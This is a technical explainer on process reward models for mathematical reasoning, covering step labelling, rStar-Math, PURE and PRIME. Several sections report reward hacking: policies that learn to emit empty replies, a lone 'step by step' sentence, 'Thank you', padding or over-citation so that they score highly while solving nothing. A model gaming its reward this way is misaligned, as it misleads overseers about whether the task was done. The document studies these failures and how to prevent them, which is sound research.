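To address this, the Qwen team kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions survived, and a PRM trained on them located errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. For their released models, they filtered 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% on best-of-8, finally ahead of the majority vote. Qwen's PRM still has the best overall ProcessBench result in the comparison reported in *Learning Process Rewards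 via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

Hard and soft labels performed alike on the raw data, but hard labels were clearly better on the filtered data. Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring more than one success for a positive label, and results got worse as the threshold rose. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) seems to conflict with this, since it finds that positive steps with very few successes behave like mislabelled negatives and harm training. Both results can hold if dropping these steps works better than labelling them negative, because some of them are correct steps on problems the completer rarely solves.

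Sampling continuations may not be worth the compute. In *FreePRM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced Math-Shepherd's step labels with the label of each solution's final answer. With a fifth of the data and without further changes to the training method, the PRM scored 28.5 on ProcessBench, almost the same as the 28.9 that Zhang and colleagues got from the Monte Carlo labels. Sun and colleagues then let the model assign some probability to "uncertain" and gave the last step more weight, which raised the score to 53.0 on the full data. ProcessBench tests correctness, so this does not show that copied labels estimate prefix values any better. For a model meant to find errors, though, copied labels are worth trying first, because sampling eight continuations for each step of a ten-step solution takes 80 extra rollouts.

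### rStar-Math: a new scorer each round

In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retrained a policy and a step scorer over four rounds on 747,000 problems. They trained the policy to imitate selected solutions instead of using the usual reinforcement learning, and trained the scorer with a loss on comparisons instead of the usual binary cross-entropy.

Each round began with a tree search. The policy proposed several versions of the next step, each with Python code, and the search discarded any whose code failed to run. It followed promising branches to a final answer, then added 1 to the score of every step on the path if the answer was right and subtracted 1 if it was wrong. A step's *Q-value* is its average score per visit. This method is related to Monte Carlo labelling, but each rollout helps label every step it passes through.

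Guan and colleagues considered Q-values too noisy to use as exact targets but accurate enough to separate the best steps from the worst. They paired the two highest-valued candidates for a step with the two lowest and trained the scorer r on the loss −ln σ(r_good − r_bad), where σ is the sigmoid function. They trained the policy on the two correct solutions per problem with the highest average Q-values.

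In the table, "policy alone" is the new policy's accuracy with a single attempt. The last two columns give the results when the new scorer guides a search by the round-1 policy, which stayed fixed for this test.

| Round | Models that ran the search | Training problems solved | Policy alone, MATH | New scorer, MATH | New scorer, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct (236 billion parameters) | 60.2% | 69.6% | 75.2% | 10.0% |
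| 2 | Round-1 policy (7 billion) | 66.6% | 73.6% | 84.1% | 26.7% |
| 3 | Round-2 policy and scorer | 77.9% | 75.8% | 85.2% | 33.3% |
| 4 | Round-3 policy and scorer | 90.3% | 78.4% | 87.0% | 43.3% |

The scorer improved most in round 2, when the number of rollouts per problem doubled from 8 to 16 and the small policy took over the search from the large model. Guan and colleagues credit the extra rollouts, which made the Q-values more reliable. In round 3, the scorer began to guide the search, so the training set gained more Olympiad problems. In round 4, the researchers gave the problems that were still unsolved 64 more rollouts, or 128 if necessary. They stopped there because 19 of the 20 unsolved problems they checked had wrong reference answers.

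Because the policy was fixed, the last two columns show that the scorers improved, but not that they needed to keep up with a changing policy. If matching the policy closely mattered most, the round-2 scorer should have done best, since it learned from the round-1 policy's solutions. The later scorers learned from newer policies and were still better at judging the old one, so richer data and better labels probably explain most of the gain. Guan and colleagues did not report the reverse test, an old scorer guiding a new policy, which would measure how much worse a scorer performs if it isn't retrained as the policy changes.

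## What reinforcement learning does to a fixed reward model

The Pong agents that avoided losing points but never tried to score were an early case of *over-optimisation*, in which further training against a reward model makes a policy worse at the real task. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. They used one large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they trained a policy against a small model, the policy's score from that model kept rising, but its score from the large model rose and then fell. Using larger reward models and more labels reduced over-optimisation but did not prevent it.

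### Why DeepSeek-R1 has no PRM

DeepSeek retrained a reward model between rounds of policy training in *DeepSeekMath*, but a year later it left PRMs out of its best-known reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. That model's reasoning training relied mainly on rules that check the answer and the format (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the decisions behind several AI projects, lists DeepSeek's reasons for abandoning PRMs early on: steps in general reasoning are hard to define, the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and the retraining pipeline needed to keep it usable adds cost and complexity.

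The first two reasons concern the difficulty of getting step labels, which retraining doesn't solve. For the third, the evidence in *DeepSeek-R1* comes from a reward model that scores the helpfulness of whole responses, not a PRM. As the policy trained against that model, its reward rose while its performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. Later experiments tested PRMs directly.

### High scores, few right answers

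In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with PRM scores as its only reward. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and ran the experiment with two public PRMs. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of success, so the reward was the last step's score. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, released by Zhang and colleagues, is designed to find the first error, so the reward was the lowest step score.

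| PRM | Reward during training | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | What the policy wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | From about 0.1 to above 0.8 | At most 3–4% | Elaborate but flawed solutions |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% | One sentence without any mathematics |

The sentence was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." It contains no error, so a model that checks for errors gives it the highest score.

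Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of the Skywork gain came from wording by rephrasing the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy had scored 0.246, so rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The remaining 57% may not all come from better reasoning, because flawed mathematics that the PRM overrates would also keep its high score after rephrasing.

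A policy this small could solve few AIME problems under any reward. The competition has 30 problems a year, so an accuracy of 3–4% is about one problem. Low accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the PRMs misled the policy, and the experiment had no run with answer matching for comparison. Skywork's reward is better evidence, because its estimate of the chance of success rose above 0.8 even though the policy almost never succeeded. The policy's size also doesn't explain why it stopped attempting the problems under Qwen's PRM.

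Some of the weaknesses existed before training. In a separate test, Tiwari and colleagues edited ProcessBench solutions and measured how the edits changed the scores from Qwen's PRM and a 7-billion-parameter version of Skywork's. Rewording a solution usually changed its score by less than 0.1, as it should. Changing the numbers in the question so that the solution no longer fitted lowered Qwen's score by 0.85 on average and Skywork's by 0.45. Inserting an unfounded assumption lowered Qwen's score by 0.78 but Skywork's by only 0.15. Deleting the question lowered Qwen's score by only 0.07 and Skywork's by 0.20, which suggests that both PRMs score solutions largely without reference to the question.

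### The sum of the scores or the lowest score

The training algorithm also affects how quickly reward hacking starts. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs is the usual practice, as in *DeepSeekMath*, of summing the scores from each step to the end. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score instead. If the steps score r_1 to r_n and step w has the lowest score, the credit for step t is

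G_t = r_w if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

The steps up to and including the worst one all get its score, and later steps get nothing.

Suppose the policy writes ten lines of general remarks about shopping before its wrong solution to Maya's problem, and the PRM gives each line a score of 0.9.

| Solution | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, 38 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer after ten lines of remarks | 11.0 | 0.3 |
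| Right answer, 28 | 2.65 | 0.8 |

With the sum, the padded wrong solution beats the right one by a wide margin. With the minimum, padding gains nothing.

In practice, PURE approximates the minimum by reweighting the scores, so that ordinary reinforcement learning code can still add them up:

r*_i = r_i × e^(−r_i/T) / Σ_j e^(−r_j/T)

Cheng and colleagues set T = 0.1, which turns scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 into 0.002, 0.005 and 0.297. These sum to 0.305, close to the minimum score of 0.3.

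Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 competition problems. With summed credit, training collapsed at step 25. The policy learned to write preliminary thoughts without ever solving the problem, because the PRM scored such thoughts highly. By step 80, its average score on five benchmarks was about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. With minimum-based credit, the best saved version of the policy reached 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 from training on answer matching alone.

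Using the minimum only delayed the problem. At step 270 the share of right answers dropped sharply while the PRM's reward rose. The policy had begun to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The average of 49.3 comes from before that point, and the researchers could not have known when to stop from the PRM's reward alone. They could see the drop because they were also checking answers, though not as part of the training. When they added answer matching to the reward for a tenth of the problems, training stayed stable and the average rose to 53.3.

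### Two PRMs from the same solutions

Gadetsky and colleagues used PURE to compare two PRMs trained on the same PRM800K solutions, one with the human labels and the other with only a language model's estimates of where each solution first goes wrong. For each possible position of the first error, their method puts a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the step at that position. The probabilities that the language model assigns to those signs measure how plausible the position is. The language model processes several marked solutions together, which makes its estimates more reliable, and the PRM is trained to pick plausible positions.

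The two PRMs were about equally good at choosing answers. When Gadetsky and colleagues used each to pick one of eight solutions, the average accuracy over three benchmarks was 60.0% for the PRM with labels and 60.1% for the one without. The PRMs behaved very differently as rewards. The researchers trained three policies with each PRM as the only reward, for up to 532 iterations, and repeated every run three times.

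| Policy | PRM trained on human labels | PRM trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapse in under 50 iterations | No reward hacking |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapse after several hundred | No reward hacking |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Collapse at about 30 | Reward hacking from about 100 |

The second column of results is evidence against DeepSeek's claim that reward hacking is inevitable, at least for runs of this length. The final Qwen2.5-Math-7B policy trained with the unlabelled PRM solved 82.9% of a 500-problem MATH sample, compared with 80.1% after training on answer matching.

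A PRM trained on human labels does not always collapse within 50 iterations. The PRM in *Stop Summation* also learned from PRM800K's human labels and lasted 270 steps with the same policy. It was built on a different language model, and its policy trained at half the learning rate, so either difference might explain the longer run. Gadetsky and colleagues tried the remedy from *Stop Summation* by adding answer matching for a tenth of the problems, but the human-labelled PRM still led to collapse in all three policies. In one run with the smallest policy, the collapse came earlier.

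The policies also hacked the two PRMs differently. With the labelled PRM, they produced empty or nearly empty responses, which scored about 0.65. With the unlabelled PRM, Qwen2.5-7B wrote one sensible opening step and stopped. For example, when asked for the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, it correctly split the equation into its two cases but didn't solve them, and the PRM scored this response 0.99.

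Gadetsky and colleagues also had the unlabelled PRM mark the PRM800K solutions, then trained a third PRM on those marks by the ordinary supervised method. Qwen2.5-7B still raised the reward, but by writing its full solution as a single long step instead of giving empty responses. The first PRM was trained by the same supervised method, so the empty responses seem to depend on the pattern of its labels. Why that pattern encourages them is still unknown.

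### Training where the true reward is known

In all these experiments, the researchers could check final answers but could not measure the quality of the reasoning in every rollout. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can measure that quality. The task involves no PRM, so it separates the effects of a faulty reward from those of a reward model that has gone out of date.

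The task is to explain why a list of rules allowed or blocked an access request based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the requester's role. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of these features, so a program can work out exactly which features settled each decision. A language model with 4 billion parameters explains a decision by citing features. Its true score is mainly an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of cited features that mattered) with recall (the share of a sufficient reason that the model cited).

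Arunkumar and colleagues trained the policy for 150 steps against the exact checker and against several faulty versions of it, and recorded the true score of every rollout. The policy started at 0.731 on held-out rule lists. Where the table gives two numbers, they come from separate runs.

| Checker used as the reward | Final true score | Steps with no learning signal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
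| Over-generous: ignores irrelevant citations | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Outcome only: checks "allow" or "block" | 0.714 | 137 |
| Outdated: one access rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Random: misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |

The over-generous checker rewards any set of features that is enough to determine the decision, even if the set includes many irrelevant ones, so the policy learned to cite nearly everything. In one late example, it named eight features when three would have been enough. In the first run, the checker's final score on the held-out rule lists was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

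The outcome-only checker did damage by providing too little training signal. Almost every rollout soon contained the right decision, so all the rollouts in a group got the same reward. Group-relative training depends on reward differences within a group, and there were none in 137 of the 150 steps.

Arunkumar and colleagues call the outdated checker "stale policy", where "policy" means the list of access rules, not the language model being trained. The checker's list is missing one rule, which changes the decision for 2% to 10% of all requests, depending on the rule. It did little harm because it still ranked explanations correctly most of the time. In a test before training, it ranked the worse of two explanations higher in at most 4.2% of pairs, compared with 20.8% for the over-generous checker and 50.4% for the outcome-only one. If a checker scores every rollout in a group too low by the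 same amount, subtracting the group average cancels the error.

The checker is a program that applies the same test to a rollout at step 150 as at step 1. The experiment therefore does not simulate distribution shift, so this result does not show that an outdated PRM is safe.

The size of the effects is also uncertain. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the over-generous test with other software, models and settings, the policy ended below the exact control in all ten comparisons, clearly so in seven. But the shortfalls, from 0.017 to 0.096, were much smaller than the original 0.218, and five attempts to explain the difference failed. One pair of runs suggests that the loss depends on the starting policy's ability. A weak starting policy lost almost nothing to the over-generous checker, while a better-trained version of the same model lost 0.087.

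### Outdated rewards and wrong rewards

Retraining on new rollouts can correct errors that appear because the policy has changed. But if the labels reward the wrong thing, new labels of the same kind will repeat the fault. The failures above include both kinds of error, and some are a mixture.

Gao and colleagues offer a rough estimate of what retraining can recover. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, a standard measure of how much their outputs differ. In their reinforcement learning runs, the true reward followed

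R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Suppose a developer covers the same distance in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round contributes (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and the k rounds add up to

R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The gain from retraining is βd ln k, which is 0.69βd for two rounds and 1.39βd for four. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to text unlike the reward model's training data, and think random error in the scores lowers α. If so, retraining makes up for distribution shift but not for noise. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. They also note that labels can differ from what people really want, a source of error their experiment excludes by design.

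Collecting more labels before training is a poor substitute for collecting them during training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the KL divergence a reward model can support grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons it learned from. Doubling the divergence that 1,000 relevant comparisons support would take 1,000,000. The proof assumes that the pairs are chosen without knowledge of how good the responses are, and the experiments sample every response from the starting policy. The limit therefore does not apply to labels gathered on the policy's newer output, which is a good reason to gather them.

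The clearest case of distribution shift comes from another run in *Stop Summation*, with process rewards doubled and answer matching on a tenth of the problems. At step 361 the policy began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, and four steps later training collapsed. Both answer matching and the PRM passed these solutions. Cheng and colleagues attribute the PRM's failure to the lack of such text in its training data. They tried withholding the reward from solutions that a repetition detector flagged, but the policy then repeated itself in ways the detector missed. Labelling current rollouts would at least add each new form of repetition to the PRM's training data as it appeared, provided the labellers marked repetition as a fault. Cheng and colleagues call for training the PRM and the policy in alternation.

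Fresh outcome labels would also correct Skywork's scores. That PRM is supposed to estimate the chance of success, but it gave scores above 0.8 to a set of solutions when at most 4% of them succeeded. Training it with binary cross-entropy on answer-matching labels would pull the average score down towards 0.04. This would remove the false reward, but the policy would still learn little because almost every label would be 0.

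The single correct opening step is harder to classify. A person asked whether the step is correct would say yes, so new correctness labels would leave its high score in place even though the solution is unfinished. Value labels would lower the score, but only if they came from the current policy, which stops before reaching the answer. An older policy would probably have continued to the answer, so its labels would still be high. The empty sentence that received full marks from Qwen's PRM is the same kind of failure.

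Cheng and colleagues attribute the empty responses to the PRM's design. It processes text from left to right, so it scores "Thank you" without any information that the response ends there. New labels could train it not to treat "Thank you" as a solution step. To detect that a solution has ended too soon, it would also need an end marker in its input.

Other errors exist before the policy changes. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) attribute one to imbalanced training data. Most steps in PRM800K are correct, and they argue that cross-entropy training on such data makes a PRM too likely to approve a step. On PRMBench, a Qwen PRM recognised 95% of correct steps but only 31% of wrong ones.

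Wrongly approving a bad solution does more lasting harm than wrongly rejecting a good one. Suppose a yes-or-no reward model accepts every correct solution and a share a of the wrong ones, and a share p of all candidates is correct. With many candidates, choosing among the accepted ones gives a correct solution with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)a)

If 20% of the policy's candidates are correct and the verifier accepts 30% of the wrong ones, accuracy can't exceed about 45%, however many candidates the policy writes. Rejecting correct candidates imposes no such ceiling and only means that the search needs more candidates. The exact-checker experiment suggests that scoring too high is also the worse error in reinforcement learning. In its original runs, checkers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as checkers that scored too low, for the same amount of misranking.

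Correcting this bias may not require new labels. Agrawal and colleagues turned PRM800K's existing labels into comparisons and trained the PRM to score a correct step above a wrong one that follows the same prefix. They made more wrong examples by placing later steps of a solution too early. On PRMBench, the share of wrong steps that the PRM approved fell from 69% to 47%, though the improvement may be smaller on benchmarks not built from PRM800K.

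New labels would not correct the checker's over-generosity. A PRM retrained on the checker's verdicts at every step would stay current with the policy, but it would still score citing eight features as highly as citing three.

None of these experiments updated the reward model during policy training, so they show how fixed rewards fail but not how much updating would have helped. "Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards" did compare a fixed PRM with an updated one. Its method, PRIME, updates the PRM at every training step.

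## PRIME: updating the model at every training step from outcome labels

Retraining a PRM during reinforcement learning normally requires new step labels for the policy's latest solutions. PRIME needs only outcome labels, which the training run already produces when it checks the policy's answers. Its scorer is an *implicit PRM*, a design introduced in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li et al., 2024). Like an ORM, an implicit PRM learns from labels on whole responses, but it can then score every token.

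### A reward made from two language models

An implicit PRM consists of two language models, which start as copies of each other. The reference model stays fixed while the other model trains. The reward for a complete response y compares the probabilities that the two models assign to it:

r(y) = β ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the reference model and β is a constant that scales the reward. The reward is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if less likely.

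A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, each given the text before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the reward splits into one score per token:

r(y) = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T, where r_t = β ln( π(y_t | earlier text) / π_ref(y_t | earlier text) )

A step's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Suppose two solutions to Maya's problem share their first two steps and differ in the subtraction. With β = 0.05, the value that Yuan and colleagues chose by experiment, the scores might be:

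| Step | Summed log ratio | Step score | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 × 2 = 10, total 22 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Right ending: 50 − 22 = 28 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Wrong ending: 50 − 22 = 38 | −30 | −1.5 | −1.0 |

Training uses the binary cross-entropy loss, with r(y) as the logit and the outcome label as the target. The log ratios of the solution that ends in 28 sum to 20, so its reward is 0.05 × 20 = 1. The sigmoid turns this into a predicted probability of 0.731, and the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313 because the answer is right. If it were wrong, the loss would be 1.313.

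This loss uses no step labels and treats every token of a response alike. For the solution that ends in 28, the gradient with respect to each token's log-probability is β(0.731 − 1) = −0.013, whether the token belongs to the subtraction or is a comma. Differences between tokens emerge only over many rollouts. The line about the notebooks appears in both right and wrong solutions, so the upward and downward updates to its score largely cancel. The line 50 − 22 = 38 appears almost only in wrong solutions, so its score falls.

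### What the running sum measures

Let q_t be the running sum after t tokens. Yuan and colleagues prove that it is a kind of expected value:

q_t = β ln( average of e^(r(y)/β) )

The average runs over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the response after those t tokens.

The proof takes a few lines. By definition, e^(r(y)/β) equals π(y)/π_ref(y). This ratio is the product of e^(q_t/β), which covers the tokens already written, and π(rest)/π_ref(rest), which covers the remainder. The part already written is the same for every continuation. The ratio for the remainder, averaged over the reference model's continuations, is

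Σ π_ref(rest) × π(rest)/π_ref(rest) = Σ π(rest) = 1

because the trained model's probabilities for all possible continuations add up to 1. The average of e^(r(y)/β) is therefore e^(q_t/β). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives the formula.

Yuan and colleagues call the running sum an exact expectation of the outcome reward, which in their formula is r(y), the reward the model has learned, not the verifier's label. The formula holds for any two language models, including a pair never trained on labeled answers, so the running sum is an exact expectation of r(y) even if r(y) is wrong.

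Even with a perfectly learned reward, the running sum would not equal the chance of success, because it is an exponential average over continuations, the same one as in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* with η = 1/β = 20. This average approaches the plain mean as β grows and the reward of the best continuation as β shrinks. A β of 0.05 is close to the second extreme. Suppose every right answer earns a reward 1 higher than every wrong one. On a scale from 0 for certain failure to 1 for certain success, a prefix then scores 0.90 if one in eight continuations succeeds and 0.99 if six in eight do, although the plain shares are 0.125 and 0.75. The continuations also come from the reference model, which may finish a solution much less reliably than the current policy does.

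The sigmoid also doesn't turn the running sum into a calibrated probability. Before the first token, the running sum is 0 for every problem, so the prediction is 0.5 whether the policy always solves the problem or never does. The average reward for right answers is also limited. If the reference model solves a problem half the time, training can at most double the combined probability of the right answers, from 0.5 to 1. Their average reward can then be at most 0.05 × ln 2 = 0.035, which gives a prediction of 0.509. A reward of 1 means that training has made a response e^20, or about 485 million, times as likely. This is possible for individual long responses, whose initial probabilities are tiny, but not for right answers in general.

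Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), who introduced PRIME in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, discuss a related limit on how well the loss can fit its labels. They argue that this limit does no harm in reinforcement learning, because it shifts the rewards of all responses to a problem equally and advantages depend on differences between rewards.

### Choosing answers without step labels

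Yuan and colleagues trained implicit PRMs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 33,000 mathematics problems, with eight solutions to each. They then used the PRMs to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to MATH problems, written by three models of different strengths. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and number of solutions, the implicit PRM trained with cross-entropy picked a right answer 48.4% of the time. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's kind of step labels for the same training solutions did so 47.8% of the time, but collecting its data and training it took about 38.8 times as much computation. The implicit PRM avoids nearly all of that computation because it doesn't require sampling continuations.

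An implicit PRM trained with the loss from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) did better, with 50.4%. Developers normally use DPO to fit language models to people's preferences. It needs both a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, whereas cross-entropy works with a single solution. In later tests with PRIME, the policies averaged 32.4% with DPO and 32.3% with cross-entropy after 96 steps. Cui and colleagues chose cross-entropy because it uses less memory.

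Yuan and colleagues found no gain from training the DPO version further on Math-Shepherd step labels. The extra training raised the scores of steps with positive labels and lowered the others. The nine results average 50.1% with it and 50.4% without it. The printed averages, 49.2% and 49.3%, are about a point too low but also show no gain. Yuan and colleagues caution against concluding that step labels are useless, since Monte Carlo labels are noisy and their method of adding them may not have been the best. They did not test human step labels.

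The PRM has to be a separate model from the policy, because training a language model to score answers can make it much worse at solving problems. After cross-entropy training, the Llama model's accuracy at solving MATH problems fell from 45.2% to 28.6%.

### One training step, line by line

Before reinforcement learning, Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 230,000 responses generated by a larger Llama model. The policy, the PRM and the reference model all began as copies of this fine-tuned model, so there was no separate PRM training stage.

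1. **Sample.** The policy writes 4 solutions to each of 256 problems, or 1,024 rollouts.
2. **Check the answers.** For mathematics, the verifier's outcome label is 1 or 0. For code, it is the share of test cases that the rollout passes.
3. **Filter the problems.** Only problems of medium difficulty for the current policy remain. The documentation for the public code, PRIME (2025), gives the range as 20% to 80% accuracy. With four solutions to a mathematics problem, this means that one, two or three must be right.
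4. **Score the tokens.** The PRM and the reference model each compute the probability of every token, and β times the log ratio is the token's score.
5. **Update the PRM.** Binary cross-entropy moves the summed score of each rollout towards its outcome label, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.
6. **Compute advantages.** These combine the token scores with the verifier's outcome rewards.
7. **Update the policy.** The update uses PPO's clipped loss and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, half that of the PRM.

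At the first step, the PRM and the reference model are identical, so every token scores 0 and the policy learns from the answer checks alone. The token scores affect the policy's training only after the PRM has learned from the policy's rollouts.

By default, the PRM scores the rollouts in step 4, before its update in step 5. Cui and colleagues also tried rescoring them after the update. This made the PRM more accurate on those rollouts, as expected after training on their labels, but the policy learned no better.

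The filter keeps correct and incorrect outcomes roughly balanced and makes training steadier. But the PRM never learns from problems that the policy always fails or always solves, so its training data do not reflect the policy's real success rates. This is another reason not to read its predictions as prefix values.

In all their experiments, Cui and colleagues turned off the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, so it didn't limit how far the rewards could shift the policy. They used the reference model only to compute the PRM's scores.

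### Combining the two rewards

PRIME computes advantages with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), an algorithm that compares each rollout with the average of the others for the same problem. The advantage of token t is

A_t = Σ γ^(s−t) (r_s − b) + (o − b_o), summed over tokens s from t to the end

Here o is the rollout's outcome reward and b_o is the average outcome reward of the other three rollouts. The baseline b is the average score per token in those three rollouts, and γ is a discount that can reduce the weight of later tokens. Keeping the two parts separate until the end avoids numerical problems from mixing rewards on different scales.

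Suppose two of the four rollouts for Maya's problem end in 28 and two end in 38, with the step scores given earlier. We treat each step as one token and set γ to 1. For a right solution, b is −0.111 and the outcome part is 1 − 1/3 = 0.667. For a wrong one, b is 0.111 and the outcome part is −0.667.

| Step | Advantage in a right solution | Advantage in a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 = 12 | 2.00 | −2.00 |
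| 5 × 2 = 10, total 22 | 1.69 | −2.09 |
| Subtraction | 1.28 | −2.28 |

With outcome rewards alone, every step would get 0.667 in a correct solution and −0.667 in a wrong one. The PRM penalises the false subtraction most. The notebook line gets 2.00 in two rollouts and −2.00 in the other two, so its advantages cancel, as they should for a step that all four share.

Like *DeepSeekMath*, PRIME sums the scores from each step to the end of the response, the practice that Cheng and colleagues blame for reward hacking. Subtracting the baseline does not remove this danger. In the right solution above, each additional line with a score of 0 would contribute 0 − (−0.111) = 0.111, so ten such lines at the start would raise the first line's advantage from 2.00 to 3.11. In a wrong solution the same lines would lower it. Whether padding raises the advantage therefore depends on how the PRM scored the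 other rollouts.

### Results against outcome rewards alone

Cui and colleagues tested the policy on five mathematics benchmarks and two programming benchmarks. After 240 steps, they report an average of 41.0% with PRIME and 36.9% with RLOO using outcome rewards alone. The seven scores listed for the outcome-only run actually average 38.1%, so PRIME's lead is 2.9 points instead of 4.1. The table uses the corrected figure. PRIME also works with other reinforcement learning algorithms, including REINFORCE, the basic method from which RLOO derives.

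| Algorithm, after 240 steps | Outcome rewards only | With PRIME | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 38.1% | 41.0% | 2.9 |
| PPO | 35.8% | 39.4% | 3.6 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0% | 37.8% | 1.8 |
| Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) | 36.1% | 37.8% | 1.7 |

The gain is positive in all four rows. That is more persuasive than the gain in any single row because some of the benchmarks are small. On AIME 2024, for example, both RLOO policies solved six problems. For the revised version of September 2025, Cui and colleagues averaged scores over 16 attempts at each problem, and PRIME led by 17.3% to 15.4% on AIME and by 49.2% to 43.8% on AMC, an easier competition.

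The larger improvement in the abstract, 15.1 points, is the difference between the policy after 592 steps of PRIME and the model before any reinforcement learning. Outcome rewards account for much of such a gain. By step 240, the average had risen 9.3 points with outcome rewards alone and 12.2 with PRIME.

PRIME's advantage in speed is clearer. It reached the outcome-only run's final training reward in 40% of the steps, hence the claim that it is 2.5 times as sample-efficient. Cui and colleagues measured this only in steps in the original February 2025 version of their paper, but added timings in the revision. A step took 28% longer with PRIME (680 seconds, up from 531), almost entirely because of the PRM update, so PRIME reached the same reward in about half the time.

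The revision also extends both runs to 800 steps, where PRIME still led by 3.7 points on the test average. With 16 rollouts per problem instead of 4, it led by about 4.4 points. These results make it less likely that the PRM only speeds up early training and that a policy trained on outcome rewards alone would soon reach the same score.

Another new experiment compares PRIME with VinePPO, which estimates the value of a prefix by sampling continuations from the current policy during training. This is close to online Monte Carlo labelling, with labels that always match the policy. On Rho-Math, a small model with 1.1 billion parameters, 96 steps took 13.94 hours with VinePPO and 1.22 hours with PRIME. Their final accuracies on 500 MATH problems were 18.4% and 18.8%, a difference of two problems.

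### A fixed PRM against updated ones

To test whether updating matters, Cui and colleagues built a second PRM, EurusPRM, by training the policy's starting model on 500,000 extra examples generated by Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. They then ran reinforcement learning with EurusPRM fixed, with EurusPRM updated at every step, and with the usual PRM, which starts as an untrained copy of the policy.

They measured a PRM's accuracy by pairing right and wrong rollouts and checking whether its total reward told them apart.

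| PRM | Accuracy during training | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM, fixed | Started high, then fell gradually | Worst |
| EurusPRM, updated | Rose | Better |
| Copy of the policy's starting model, updated | Rose | Best |

The two EurusPRM runs start with identical PRMs and differ only in whether the PRM keeps learning, a comparison that the experiments with fixed PRMs lacked. The fixed PRM became less accurate as the policy changed, and it led to a worse policy. Some other fixed PRMs have done more harm. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), process rewards from a frozen Qwen PRM cut the policy's accuracy to about 4%, even with outcome rewards added.

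More surprisingly, half a million extra examples made the PRM worse. Cui and colleagues suspect distribution shift, since the extra solutions came from other models, while the untrained copy learned only from the policy's own rollouts. Another possible reason is that EurusPRM's scores, including any mistakes it has learned, influence the policy from the first step, while the copy's scores start at 0. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but it shows that a PRM with regular updates may not need a separate training stage.

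PRIME does not include a separate run with a fixed copy of the starting model as the PRM, because that PRM would score every token 0 throughout training. Such a run would be the same as training on outcome rewards alone, so PRIME's lead over RLOO also measures the effect of updating this PRM. But that lead combines the effects of adding token scores and keeping the PRM current. Only the EurusPRM runs isolate the effect of the updates.

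### Accurate on responses, untested on steps

The accuracy in this comparison applies to whole responses, not to steps. A PRM can rank every correct solution above every incorrect one and still give its lowest score to a step other than the one with the error. Rearranging the step scores in Maya's failed solution so that the −1.5 fell on the notebook line instead of the subtraction would change neither the total reward nor the measured accuracy.

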